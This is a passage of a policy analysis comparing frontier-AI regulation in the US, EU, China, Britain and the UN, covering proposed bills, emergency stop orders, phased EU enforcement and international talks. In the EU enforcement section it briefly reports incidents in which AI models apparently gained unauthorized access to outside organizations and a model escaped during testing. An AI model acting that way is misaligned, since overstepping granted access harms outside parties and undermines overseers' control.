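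These laws matter outside their own states. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds an emerging consensus that developers should write and publish safety frameworks, and cites the state bills as evidence. Ziosi (2026) argues in *Trust but Verify* that how California implements SB 53 will affect AI governance in the rest of the country and abroad.

The federal government has opposed state rules without replacing them. In December 2025, Trump ordered the creation of a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. According to AGORA's *Executive Order on Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the same order restricts some federal funding, including broadband grants, for states that do not go along with a proposed national framework. But a president cannot repeal a state law by executive order. A court has to strike it down, or Congress has to pre-empt it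 by passing a federal law that overrides it.

### From a request to a deadline

In June 2026, the Trump administration issued an order that asks developers for up to 30 days of early access to frontier models. Cameron (2026), in *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance*, observed that this was a major shift from a more hands-off policy. Shortly before, Trump had backed away from an earlier draft order on AI safety.

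The June order's binding commands apply only to officials. It gave them 60 days to create a classified process for measuring models' hacking abilities and to design a voluntary testing framework. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". A threshold based on what a model can do is more useful than a compute threshold for deciding what to test. But this threshold is secret and measures only hacking, so a model that could help design a pathogen would not count unless it was also good at hacking. Crossing the threshold doesn't oblige the developer to do anything.

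Under the licensing clause in the text published by the White House, the order's section on frontier models does not authorize a mandatory license. Another clause preserves whatever powers agencies already have by law. Readers often take the licensing clause to be a ban on licensing, but the order leaves Congress free to create a licensing system and the president free to try the older statutes.

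The White House issued a further executive order, *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence* (2026), on September 29. The same day, Trump signed a safety accord with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight.

A White House task force called the Super Intelligence Force oversees the accord. According to Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, it began work in October with a 120-day deadline that falls in early 2027. The force told companies to report incidents in which their models behaved dangerously, and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated".

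The accord had no dates until December 3, when the task force and company leaders agreed on deadlines for four of its main goals. By December 31, each company is to have an internal team and an external auditor monitoring the safety of its models (Faisal, 2026, *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*). Board reviews and standards for the companies' controls are due in January, Stan reports. Having auditors in place a few weeks before the standards does little harm, but if the standards are delayed, the auditors will have to check companies against whatever rules the companies already have.

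None of this is law. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026), quoting the news site Semafor, calls the accord "nonbinding", and Faisal notes that it carries no penalty for missing a date. A public promise can still have some legal effect because the Federal Trade Commission can pursue companies that deceive their customers, but such cases are slow and address the deception rather than the model's danger. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House is considering whether to give the accord legal force. Penalties for companies would need an act of Congress.

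The voluntary system already stops some models temporarily, and the Cato Institute's complaint about unexplained delays is serious whether or not one supports regulation. A company that complies with an informal request gets no written finding, no deadline and no decision it can appeal. A libertarian can reasonably conclude that the reviews should end, but if they continue, a statute that limits them would treat developers more fairly.

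### Six proposals in Congress

Most of the current proposals derive from or respond to the Great American AI Act. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released it as a 269-page discussion draft in June, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). *Congress moves at tech pace* reports that the draft's provisions on frontier models became a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, seven weeks later. Trahan has since revised that bill without Obernolte's formal support.

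Two more texts appeared in early December. Senator Adam Schiff, a Democrat, introduced the MONITOR Act on December 3, according to Targeted News Service. Representatives Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Republican, released a draft of the SAFE AI Act. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares both with the revised FRONTIER Act. In October, Politico published Anthropic's confidential draft, which the company had circulated in Congress.

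| Proposal | Regulator | Who tests | Standard for a stop order | Licensing | Pre-emption | Status and start dates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Great American AI Act | CAISI, with a basis in statute | Independent verification organizations, twice a year for large developers | No stop order among its main provisions | None for models | State laws on AI development, for three years | Discussion draft, June 2026 |
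| FRONTIER Act, original | New under secretary of commerce | Licensed verification organizations, for the very largest developers | Written finding of "imminent catastrophic risk" | For the verifiers only | New state duties on frontier transparency, audits and incident reports | Introduced July 2026; rules within 180 days of enactment, company frameworks and audits within a year |
| FRONTIER Act, revised | New regulator in the Commerce Department | Independent verification organizations | Government can block dangerous models | No model license or binding federal safety standards | Stronger state laws survive | Under discussion, December 2026 |
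| MONITOR Act | New regulator in the Commerce Department | Independent verification organizations | Regulator can withhold approval | Approval before release | Stronger state laws survive | Introduced December 2026 |
| SAFE AI Act | CAISI, in the Commerce Department | Government evaluators inside companies | Model seems unacceptably dangerous; separate emergency orders | No general license, but models must meet federal standards | Stronger state laws survive | Discussion draft, December 2026; emergency orders almost at once, most other measures after 18 months |
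| Anthropic's leaked draft | Government must apply to a court | Evaluators who need no license | Proof of imminent catastrophic risk | None | Some state laws, with the wording under revision | Leaked October 2026 |

The proposals became stricter over the six months. Nextgov's *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (2026) describes a Great American AI Act that would write CAISI into law and put it in charge of developing standards. FPF's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* lists the Act's main duties for frontier developers as transparency, incident reports, whistleblower protections and outside verification. By December, every major bill included some power to block a model.

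The definition of a frontier developer also changed. The June draft covered only companies with revenue above $50 million. *The best AI bill Congress hasn't introduced yet* pointed out that this exempted well-funded companies with nothing to sell, such as Ilya Sutskever's Safe Superintelligence. The July bill partly fixed this. According to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* (2026), anyone who trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations is a frontier developer, must report serious incidents and can receive an emergency order. But developers must undergo annual audits only if they have revenue above $50 million and have spent at least $1 billion on AI over three years. A laboratory that spent billions in secret and sold nothing would therefore escape the audits most likely to reveal that it needed an emergency order.

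Another weakness of the bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), is that it allows the under secretary to raise the compute threshold by regulation but not to lower it. The drafters wanted to spare smaller developers as computing power became cheaper. But if better algorithms let companies build dangerous models with less computation, the under secretary would have to ask Congress for permission to cover them. Letting the under secretary move the threshold in both directions would be safer, perhaps with a longer notice period for lowering it.

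The bills also differ on who should do the testing. FRONTIER and MONITOR rely on private verification organizations, while SAFE would put government evaluators inside the companies. Schiff had praised the idea of "truly independent monitors" within AI companies in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (Schiff, 2026). The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) suggests that because there are only about five frontier laboratories, government testing could be faster and more independent than testing by a private market that has yet to be created. It also warns that CAISI's staff and tools limit how strong a required test can be.

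To keep private verifiers honest, the original FRONTIER Act would require them to hold a license, which the under secretary could revoke if models they had approved turned out to be unsafe. Congress would also get an annual report on their independence. But developers would choose and hire their own verifiers, and the bill would protect verifiers from lawsuits over a catastrophe unless their willful misconduct caused death or serious injury. Few firms would take the work without some protection, but protection this broad leaves the threat of losing a license as almost the only check on verifiers.

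SAFE goes furthest because it extends beyond judging individual models. Hashim and colleagues report that under the bill, CAISI could limit how quickly a company's capabilities grow and require a given level of human oversight, which would in effect let it forbid fully automated AI research. No other bill had directly addressed the speed of development. The draft would also make developers liable when their models take unintended actions against third parties.

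Several narrower bills would let other parts of government order a model stopped. The Lieu–Moran bill would let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown in certain emergencies (Roll Call, *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill*, 2026). Senator John Kennedy, a Republican, had a separate kill-switch bill ready in September (Stanciuc, *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*, 2026). A draft from Senate negotiators would impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the government block unsafe models (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026).

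### A model found dangerous two weeks before release

Suppose one of the largest developers plans to release a model in 14 days. The developer's outside evaluator finds that the model gives reliable, unpublished instructions for making a biological weapon, but the developer still wants to release it.

Under the law in December 2026, no government official could have been confident of having the power to stop the release. The model might not have qualified for the voluntary federal tests, which cover hacking. An auditor hired under the September accord could warn the company's board, and officials could call its chief executive. That might well be enough, since few executives would want to ignore such a warning. But an executive who disagreed with the evaluator, or who believed a competitor was about to release something similar, might release the model anyway.

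**The original FRONTIER Act.** The evaluator, here a licensed verification organization, would have to decide whether the model poses an "imminent" catastrophic risk. If so, it must refer the matter to the secretary of commerce within 72 hours, leaving at least 11 days. The secretary must consult the under secretary but does not need her agreement. The secretary can issue a provisional order on a preliminary determination, without giving the company the usual notice and chance to fix the problem if the danger is too close to allow it. The order takes effect as soon as the company receives it.

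If that happens on day 5, the provisional order lasts until day 50. A final order, which needs a full written finding, could then hold the model back for another 90 days, until 18 weeks after the planned release. Renewal requires a fresh finding. The company could not get around the order by fine-tuning and renaming the model, because the order covers modified versions unless it exempts them. Each violation could cost up to $10 million a day, and willful violations are crimes. For a company just above the bill's $5 billion revenue line for the largest developers, the fine is more than twice its average daily revenue. For a company as large as Google, the threat of prosecution would matter more than the fine.

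Much depends on the word "imminent", which the bill defines as "present or impending". The government would argue that a fixed release date makes the danger impending. The developer would answer that a model on its own servers has not hurt anyone and that its safeguards will work. If the evaluator is worried but unwilling to call the risk imminent, the process is much slower. The evaluator has seven days to send a supplemental report to the developer and the under secretary. The developer then has up to 21 days to give the under secretary its formal response, along with the evaluator's opinion of that response. The response could arrive on day 28, two weeks after the model went on sale.

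Under the MONITOR Act, a developer would need approval before releasing a model, so the regulator could block the release without proving that a catastrophe was close. A dangerous model would stay off the market while officials were still debating how dangerous it was. Critics worry that a slow or timid regulator could hold back a safe model the same way. A release license also does less to address a company's internal use of a model, which can last weeks or months, whereas the FRONTIER Act's emergency orders can cover internal use and further training.

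Once the SAFE AI Act was fully in force, government evaluators would test the model before the company used it internally, so they would probably find the problem well before the final two weeks. The secretary could then block the release. But most of these measures would start only 18 months after enactment. If Congress passed the bill on July 1, 2027, they would begin on January 1, 2029, less than three weeks before the end of Trump's term. Until then, the secretary could issue emergency orders, a power that would start almost immediately, but would have no resident evaluators or federal standards to support them.

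That order makes sense for an emergency power, and the delay gives CAISI time to hire. But the power is useful only if somebody notices the emergency. A better sequence would put a small government team inside the largest companies within a few months, with a right to see test results, and leave the detailed standards until later.

Under Anthropic's leaked draft, the government could block a model only by first persuading a court of an imminent catastrophic risk, The Next Web reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (October 2026). Judges can act within days when they have to, but officials would still need to assemble technical evidence and persuade the court before the release. Under the FRONTIER Act, they could stop the model first and defend the decision afterward.

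### Pre-emption

State laws have caused the most trouble for federal bills. Obernolte and Trahan argued that the risks of AI "don't stop at state lines", in an article quoted in DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). Representative Scott Peters, a sponsor of the original FRONTIER Act, praised its uniform standards as an alternative to fifty sets of state rules, according to the Office of Rep. Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*. They have a point, because a frontier model is the same product in every state and describing it in several formats does little to make it safer.

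The case against pre-emption is that Congress might replace working state laws with something weaker. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called the Great American AI Act the best federal framework yet proposed for frontier safety, but judged it harmful overall as written because it would override so much state law. In September, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and other organizations asked Senate leaders to establish binding standards set by government, require independent audits and preserve strong state laws. The SAFE draft comes closest to meeting those requests. The revised FRONTIER Act protects state laws but leaves out binding federal standards.

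The July version of FRONTIER had already narrowed the conflict with state law. It would have prevented states from imposing new duties on transparency, audits and incident reports for catastrophic risks, but would have kept general laws, protections for children and rules about how people use AI. None of the three main bills in December overrides stronger state laws, which Hashim and colleagues call "a remarkable shift in what's politically acceptable".

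Supporters of a strong law may regret giving up pre-emption of state law so early, since companies want uniform rules from Congress more than anything else. If a compromise brings pre-emption back, its start date will matter as much as its scope. If Congress cancelled the state audit rules on the day of enactment but began federal audits a year later, developers would have fewer duties during that year than they have now. Pre-emption could instead begin separately for each subject, when the federal duty on that subject takes effect.

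### Committees, elections and money

By mid-September, House committees had approved 11 AI bills, but none had reached the House floor (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). The original FRONTIER Act went to both the Energy and Commerce Committee and the Science Committee, so more than one chairman could delay it (LegiScan, 2026, *US HB9925*). In the Senate, Hawley and Blumenthal pressed congressional leaders to hold a vote on their bill (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*).

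The choice of department makes this harder. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill relies on the Department of Energy, the Lieu–Moran bill on Homeland Security, and the three main December bills on Commerce. Different committees oversee these departments and tend to defend their jurisdiction. Sponsors can reduce this resistance by recruiting members of the relevant committee. Of the four representatives who joined Obernolte and Trahan in releasing the June draft, only Erin Houchin and Peters sat on Energy and Commerce, according to IAPP's *A bipartisan blockbuster bill on AI*. Beyer says the SAFE draft's sponsors are working with the committees concerned.

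Sponsors will also have to reintroduce any bill that has not passed by January 2027, because bills expire when a Congress ends. Democrats will then take control, choose the committee chairs and decide which bills get hearings. That helps Trahan, Schiff, Beyer and Jacobs, but most legislation needs 60 votes in the Senate, and Trump can veto what passes. The SAFE draft is the only one of the three with a Republican sponsor. To reach the president's desk in 2027, a bill creating a regulator will probably have to resemble something his administration has already accepted, such as outside audits and testing before release, with an emergency order added.

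AI companies and investors will spend heavily to influence the result. Leading the Future, a network of political committees backed by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, began in 2025 with more than $100 million. In their newsletter, Hashim and colleagues expect AI spending on the 2028 election to far exceed that on the 2026 midterms. But Anthropic has funded a rival group that supports safeguards, and Schiff says the biggest AI companies are "clamoring for regulation". Their support deserves some caution, because Anthropic's own draft was weaker than the main bills. Public opinion is at odds with the industry's spending. In a poll published in the same newsletter, voters wanted the next president to support an AI slowdown.

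### Innovation and China

Opponents of a stop order argue that it would slow useful products, favor large companies and help China catch up. The objection about favoring large companies is the easiest to answer, because the original FRONTIER Act reserves its verification system for developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. A startup that adapts another company's model would rarely come near those figures.

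Delay is a real drawback, since a provisional order followed by one final order could hold back a model for 135 days, about three-quarters of the six-month lead over China that MIRI assumes. But the order would apply to one developer's model, and its American competitors could keep working. The country would lose the full 135 days only if the blocked model were far ahead of all the others, and officials would have the most reason to examine a model that far ahead. Delay is a stronger objection to a licensing system, which could hold up every release and not just the alarming ones.

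The argument about China is stronger for models that are already available. A regulator could forbid an American company to release a model while a Chinese company published the weights of one that was nearly as capable. The FRONTIER Act covers any developer operating in American commerce, so the secretary could issue an order against a foreign company too, but he could not recall weights that people had already downloaded. Stopping the American model would achieve little against dangers that an open Chinese model already presents, though it would still delay new ones. The secretary should have to state in his written finding which kind of danger he faces.

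### Surviving in court

A company that loses weeks of sales on its best model will sue, and it might argue that publishing a model is speech, that the government denied it a fair hearing, or that Congress never clearly gave officials so much power. Since 2024, federal judges no longer have to defer to an agency's reading of an ambiguous statute, so vague wording is now riskier for a regulator.

The original FRONTIER Act prepares for this better than the informal reviews could. An emergency order must describe the facts behind it and the conditions for lifting it. The company can demand a fast hearing, in which the secretary bears the burden of proof, and then go to the federal courts in Washington, D.C. These provisions also answer much of Cato's objections. But they do not specify how likely a catastrophe must be to meet the basic standard, which the summary calls a "foreseeable, material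 risk", so two honest experts could read the same test results and disagree about whether a model meets it.

The bill also makes emergency orders the only way for federal officials to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. That would protect developers from a president who preferred to use the Defense Production Act or emergency economic powers. But if the courts suspended the new power, officials might have fewer options than they had before Congress acted, because they could no longer improvise with the older powers. Congress could avoid that by letting officials use the older powers while a court blocked the new one.

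## Phasing in powers by law: the European Union, China and Britain

The European Union already has a law of the kind Congress is debating. Its AI Act introduced powers over frontier developers in stages, on dates fixed in advance. Chinese ministries instead issue binding rules for one type of AI service at a time. Britain built a strong testing institute first and postponed the law that would give the institute powers.

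### The European calendar

According to the OECD, the European Commission set up a regulator, the AI Office, on 24 January 2024, about six months before the EU's AI Act entered into force. The Act's bans on particularly harmful uses, such as systems that manipulate people, applied first. Duties for developers of general-purpose models followed in August 2025, and the Commission could enforce them a year later. Rules for high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, were due in August 2026, with an extra year for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices.

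In July 2026 an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, changed the dates when the EU AI Act's rules for high-risk systems start to apply. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 113* gives the original dates below, and ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application* gives most of the current ones.

| Step | Original date | Date now |
|---|---|---|
| Entry into force | 1 August 2024 | Unchanged |
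| Prohibited uses | 2 February 2025 | Unchanged, but new bans on sexual deepfakes made without consent and on child abuse material start on 2 December 2026 |
| Duties for general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
| Commission's power to enforce those duties | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |
| Machine-readable marks on AI-generated content | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 for systems already on the market |
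| High-risk systems in listed uses, such as hiring | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 (16 months later) |
| High-risk systems in regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 (12 months later) |

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the text of the Omnibus, gives two main reasons for the delay. The technical standards that explain how companies can comply were late, and so were the national authorities that would supervise those companies. Europe's standards bodies were originally due to finish in April 2025. As a fallback, the Act let the Commission write common specifications itself, but the regulation lists those as late too.

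The Commission had proposed linking the start of the high-risk rules to the availability of standards, with December 2027 as the latest date for the listed uses. Legislators chose fixed dates instead, for legal certainty. If the standards are late again, the rules will start without them unless legislators pass another delay.

None of this postponed the rules for frontier developers. Christoph notes that the delay to the high-risk rules does not directly affect the Commission's powers over general-purpose models.

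### What the AI Office can do to a developer

The European Commission usually starts with informal technical dialogues with developers, which *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* calls the "first tool of choice". Formal powers are for cases where dialogue is not enough.

If a developer's answers to a formal information request are insufficient, the AI Office can evaluate the model after consulting a board of member states. The Commission can demand access through the model's programming interface or to its source code, and can appoint independent experts to evaluate the model. It can then ask for changes, but under Article 93 it can demand measures to reduce a systemic risk only if an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern". Restricting, withdrawing or recalling a model needs only to be "necessary and appropriate", so on paper the Commission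 could justify these harsher measures more easily.

Under the European Commission's *Article 101*, the maximum fine for refusing any of these demands is €15 million or 3 percent of turnover, whichever is higher. The same maximum applies to refused information requests, although Christoph gives a lower figure for them. Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the developer its preliminary findings and hear the developer's reply. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

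These powers would take effect slowly if a model were found dangerous two weeks before release. The Commission could ask the developer to hold the model back, but the articles set no deadline for the request and provide no emergency order. A developer with $5 billion in revenue could release the model and face a fine of at most $150 million, months or years later. Under the original FRONTIER Act in Congress, the maximum penalty would reach $150 million after 15 days.

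The Omnibus did strengthen the AI Office in another way, by putting it in charge of most AI products whose maker also develops the underlying model, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, and of AI built into the largest online platforms. For these products the Office can inspect business premises, with police help if necessary, and order a company to keep documents. Daily penalties can reach 5 percent of average daily turnover. The articles on models contain no comparable right of entry. Until the high-risk rules start, the new powers mainly support the bans and the transparency rules.

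### The code of practice and the year without enforcement

The Code of Practice was supposed to make the year before enforcement useful. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. It came out in July 2025, two months late but three weeks before the duties began.

*Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reports that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI signed the code. Elon Musk's AI company accepted only the safety and security chapter. Signing does not prove that a company complies with the Act, but the Commission must consider the company's commitments under the code when it sets a fine. The original Act let the Commission approve a code and give it general validity across the EU. The Omnibus removed that power, so the code is likely to stay voluntary.

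The weakness of the arrangement became clear in the spring of 2026, when Anthropic's Mythos model alarmed European officials with its hacking abilities. The law had been in force for more than a year and a half, but officials still depended on Anthropic's willingness to give them access. IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model* reports that Anthropic declined a meeting with members of the European Parliament, reportedly because the invitation came at short notice. A Commission spokesman said it would make sure it got access to Mythos, if needed, once its powers began in August. Pisonero Hernández says in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* that Anthropic did offer access to the EU's cybersecurity agency.

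### Enforcement since August 2026

The AI Office began with its mildest formal power, the request for information. It sent the first requests on 24 August, three weeks after the powers took effect, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Borak's *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (2026) reports that the requests went to more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia. Developers of the most advanced models received extra questions about systemic risk.

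Two incidents from the summer then became the first real test: the OpenAI break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and an Anthropic model's unauthorized access to three outside organizations. In September, a Commission spokesman warned that "we can also restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (quoted in Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). The AI Office decided that the documents the two companies had volunteered were insufficient and sent them formal requests, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relays reporting by Euronews. In November, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) described further questions about how many incidents had occurred, how they affected the EU and what the companies had changed.

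By early December the Commission had announced no evaluations, recalls or fines. In October it was still drafting procedural rules on time limits for fines and on companies' access to its files (Rijo, 2026, *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock*).

The law itself may be an obstacle. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) questions whether the Act covers a model that escapes during testing, since much of it concerns products on the market. The Commission has a reasonable answer. A developer must notify it on learning that a model under development will be among the most advanced, so the Act reaches some models before release. But a duty to notify is a weak legal basis for punishing a failed experiment, and anyone drafting a new law should cover internal testing explicitly.

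American pressure gives the Commission another reason for caution. After the Commission announced an €890 million fine on Google under a different law, Donald Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and threatened it with serious consequences. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a nonprofit that helped organize a letter calling for firm enforcement, told Soares that the first three to six months would probably shape enforcement for years. She wants the Office to concentrate on the few companies with the most capable models.

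It has little choice, given its size. In July 2026 a Commission official counted 145 staff, including 38 in the AI safety team and 34 in the compliance team. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) puts the safety team slightly lower. The safety team has little more than one specialist for each company that received questions in August. The Commission has asked for 38 more posts in the 2027 budget. Even if all of them went to these two teams, the total would be 110, well short of the 160 supervisory staff that outside experts recommend by 2030.

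The EU AI Office has problems with hiring as well as money. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* reported that the office had more than 125 staff and planned to reach 160 within the year. Applications for lead scientific adviser closed in December 2024, but the Commission did not announce the appointment of Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist, until July 2026 (European Commission, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, 2026). The panel of 60 independent scientists whose alerts can prompt an evaluation had only recently held its first meeting.

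### China: narrow rules from existing ministries

China has no general AI statute. Its main AI regulator is the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which was already policing online content before it took on AI. It issues rules for one kind of service at a time, often jointly with other ministries. Rules on recommendation algorithms took effect in March 2022, followed by rules on synthetic media in January 2023, generative AI in August 2023 and the labeling of AI-generated content in September 2025. The State Council, China's cabinet, listed a general AI law in its legislative plans for 2023 and 2024 but left it out in 2025.

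This method is fast. The CAC published its draft rules on generative AI in April 2023, and the final rules applied four months later. The last of the EU's high-risk rules will apply more than seven years after the Commission first proposed them in 2021. Chinese officials do not have to win over an elected parliament, and companies have little chance of defeating them in court. But the government softened the generative AI rules after consultation, most importantly by exempting research and services not offered to the Chinese public.

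China's rules also start with some of the strongest powers. Before launching a chatbot that could influence public opinion, a company must carry out a security assessment and register with the authorities, and in practice it waits for their acceptance. A national standard lists what to test, including how often the model refuses forbidden questions. Most of the standard concerns illegal or politically unwelcome content, discrimination, and violations of privacy or copyright. Guidance on more extreme dangers, such as loss of control, is largely voluntary.

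China therefore has something close to licensing for public chatbots, but little binding control over the training or internal use of frontier models. A democracy could copy China's narrow scope and its use of an existing regulator without copying the censorship. This approach would work less well for catastrophic risks, because a model may be dangerous before any ministry recognizes it as a distinct type of service.

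### Britain: testers without powers

Britain started by building technical expertise. In 2023 the government created a taskforce with £100 million in initial funding, and that November turned it into the AI Safety Institute, which was later renamed the AI Security Institute. The institute recruited researchers from leading companies and universities and built a technical staff of more than 100. In late 2024 the institute and its American counterpart tested new models from Anthropic and OpenAI before their release.

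The law was supposed to follow. The Labour Party promised binding rules for the few companies that develop the most powerful models, and the King's Speech of July 2024, which set out the government's program, repeated the plan. Ministers then postponed the bill, partly to consider a broader one that would also cover copyright. In December 2026 the institute still had no legal right to demand a model or stop its release.

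Starting with expertise makes it easier for companies to trust the institute, because it cannot punish them, and lets its staff improve their methods before mistakes have legal consequences. Europe would have benefited from such a team in August 2026. But good voluntary cooperation makes a law look less urgent, and nothing in the British sequence required ministers to follow the institute with one. The institute also has a reason to avoid upsetting the companies whose models it needs.

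### What a fixed calendar gains

In Britain, supporters of regulation have to win a vote. A schedule written into law solves this problem. Once legislators have passed it, each new power takes effect by default, and opponents need another vote to stop it.

In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, asked for a two-year pause in the EU's rules for both high-risk systems and general-purpose models. The EU eventually delayed the rules for high-risk systems by 12 to 16 months but did not delay those for general-purpose models. The code of practice probably helped to protect the rules for general-purpose models, because companies could no longer argue that they had no guidance on how to comply.

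Phasing in powers also gives companies and regulators time to prepare. Developers had a year to get ready for their duties and another year before the Commission could fine them. The Commission had the same two years to write guidance and hire staff. The companies used the time better than the Commission did, perhaps because only they faced a penalty for being late.

### The case for and against the delays

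Supporters of the Omnibus had a good practical argument for postponing the requirements. A hospital supplier or recruitment company cannot easily follow a broad legal duty without a standard, and hiring lawyers to guess at its meaning costs a small company proportionately more. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* attributes the delay partly to a wish to have the standards ready before the requirements apply. The rules would also have been difficult to enforce in countries without a working authority.

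The delay's drawbacks are less visible. People whom a high-risk system wrongly rejects for a job or a loan must wait longer for protection, and companies that prepared on time spent money that their slower competitors saved. The Omnibus entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the original deadline, so a careful company had to prepare for rules that were then postponed. The delay also rewards industry for late standards, since its experts sit on the committees that write them.

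The 16-month delay to the high-risk rules also permanently exempts more products, because the rules generally cover a system already on the market only if its design changes significantly after they start. Companies can keep selling new units of an exempt model. Systems intended for public authorities are an exception and must comply by August 2030. Legislators could have kept the delay and closed this gap by giving every older system a final deadline, as the Act does for general-purpose models released before August 2025. Agence Europe's *AI Act obligations officially enter into force in EU* reports that those models have until 2027.

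On balance, delaying the high-risk rules was defensible, but the case for delay would be much weaker for frontier models, because a few rich companies build them and the code of practice already exists. Waiting is also riskier when capabilities change within months. Mythos appeared four months before the Commission could demand to see it, which legislators setting dates in 2024 could not have anticipated. This is the main argument for using triggers as well as fixed dates.

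A drafter can fix part of the problem without predicting anything by having the power to demand information and access, backed by a modest fine for refusal, start on the same day as the duties. Larger fines and recalls could still wait a year. The regulator would spend that year studying the models, including those whose developers are reluctant to give access.

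## Opening international talks: the United Nations and the US–China channel

A regulator in Brussels or Washington has little control over a model that a foreign company trains and uses in its own country. Most roadmaps therefore include an international stage, and many begin it with bodies that impose no duties, such as forums for government talks and panels that collect evidence. In 2026 governments were pursuing two such routes, one through the United Nations and one directly between the United States and China.

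### The UN panel and the Global Dialogue

The UN General Assembly created two bodies in August 2025. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI summarizes research on AI's risks and opportunities. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance brings together governments, companies, scientists and civil society for two days a year. *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (Camelli and de Mooij, 2026) traces both to an advisory body that Secretary-General Guterres convened in 2023. The advisory body recommended them in its final report in September 2024, and UN members endorsed the idea the same month in the Global Digital Compact, a nonbinding agreement on digital technology.

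The panel has 40 members, who serve for three years in a personal capacity. No more than two may share a nationality or an employer. They write one main report a year, which should inform policy without recommending specific policies. Their remit excludes military AI. Guterres chose the members from more than 2,600 candidates, and the General Assembly appointed them in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2. The United States and Paraguay voted against, although two of the members are American.

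A panel of this kind can help governments prepare for a treaty. Governments set up the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change in 1988 and agreed on a climate convention in 1992, two years after the panel published its first assessment. But climate scientists can measure the atmosphere without a company's permission, whereas much of the evidence about frontier models is inside a few companies, and the UN panel has no right to demand it.

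The panel also has a faster competitor. At the Bletchley summit in November 2023, governments commissioned a scientific report on advanced AI led by Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, and an interim version came out six months later. The UN took 17 months after the advisory body's recommendation just to appoint the panel's members. The UN panel's main advantage is its mandate from all member states, which makes it harder for a government to dismiss the findings as the opinion of a few rich countries.

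The Dialogue is weaker still. Camelli and de Mooij describe it as a "non-negotiating format", so no meeting can end in a treaty or binding decision. Its formal product is a summary by two co-chairs. The General Assembly scheduled the first meeting for Geneva in July 2026, alongside an existing AI conference, and the second for May 2027. The co-chairs for the first meeting were the UN ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia. The UN provided no new money from its regular budget, and the organizers depend on voluntary contributions and borrowed staff. In September 2026, the European Commission and 21 countries were still asking UN members to consider a body that could verify compliance.

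### Three plans for the UN route

Camelli and de Mooij, who work at New York University's Center on International Cooperation, want the Dialogue to use its first two meetings to produce a single framework with six annexes:

- a common way to evaluate frontier models, with shared risk categories and thresholds for disclosure
- a declaration on AI and the integrity of information
- a plan for sharing access to computing power, data and skills
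- guidelines for governments' own use of AI
- a mechanism to make national rules more compatible
- a paper on options for permanent institutions, such as a council or an observatory.

The 2026 meeting would set the agenda and test the main assumptions. Organizers would then have ten months for regional consultations and written submissions before more structured drafts went to the 2027 meeting. This schedule is practical for a discussion but very tight for six agreements. Europe's standards bodies had more staff and a legal deadline, and they still could not finish the technical standards for one law on time.

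The plan also calls for annexes that governments can negotiate, but governments cannot negotiate anything in the Dialogue. Somebody would have to take the drafts elsewhere, probably to the General Assembly, and the plan would be stronger if it specified that handover.

Many governments have little reason to attend a meeting about testing models they do not build, but the annex on access gives them one. Dropping that annex and starting with the one on evaluation would save time, because the network of AI safety institutes has already written guidance on automated tests, but the plan would probably lose most of its supporters.

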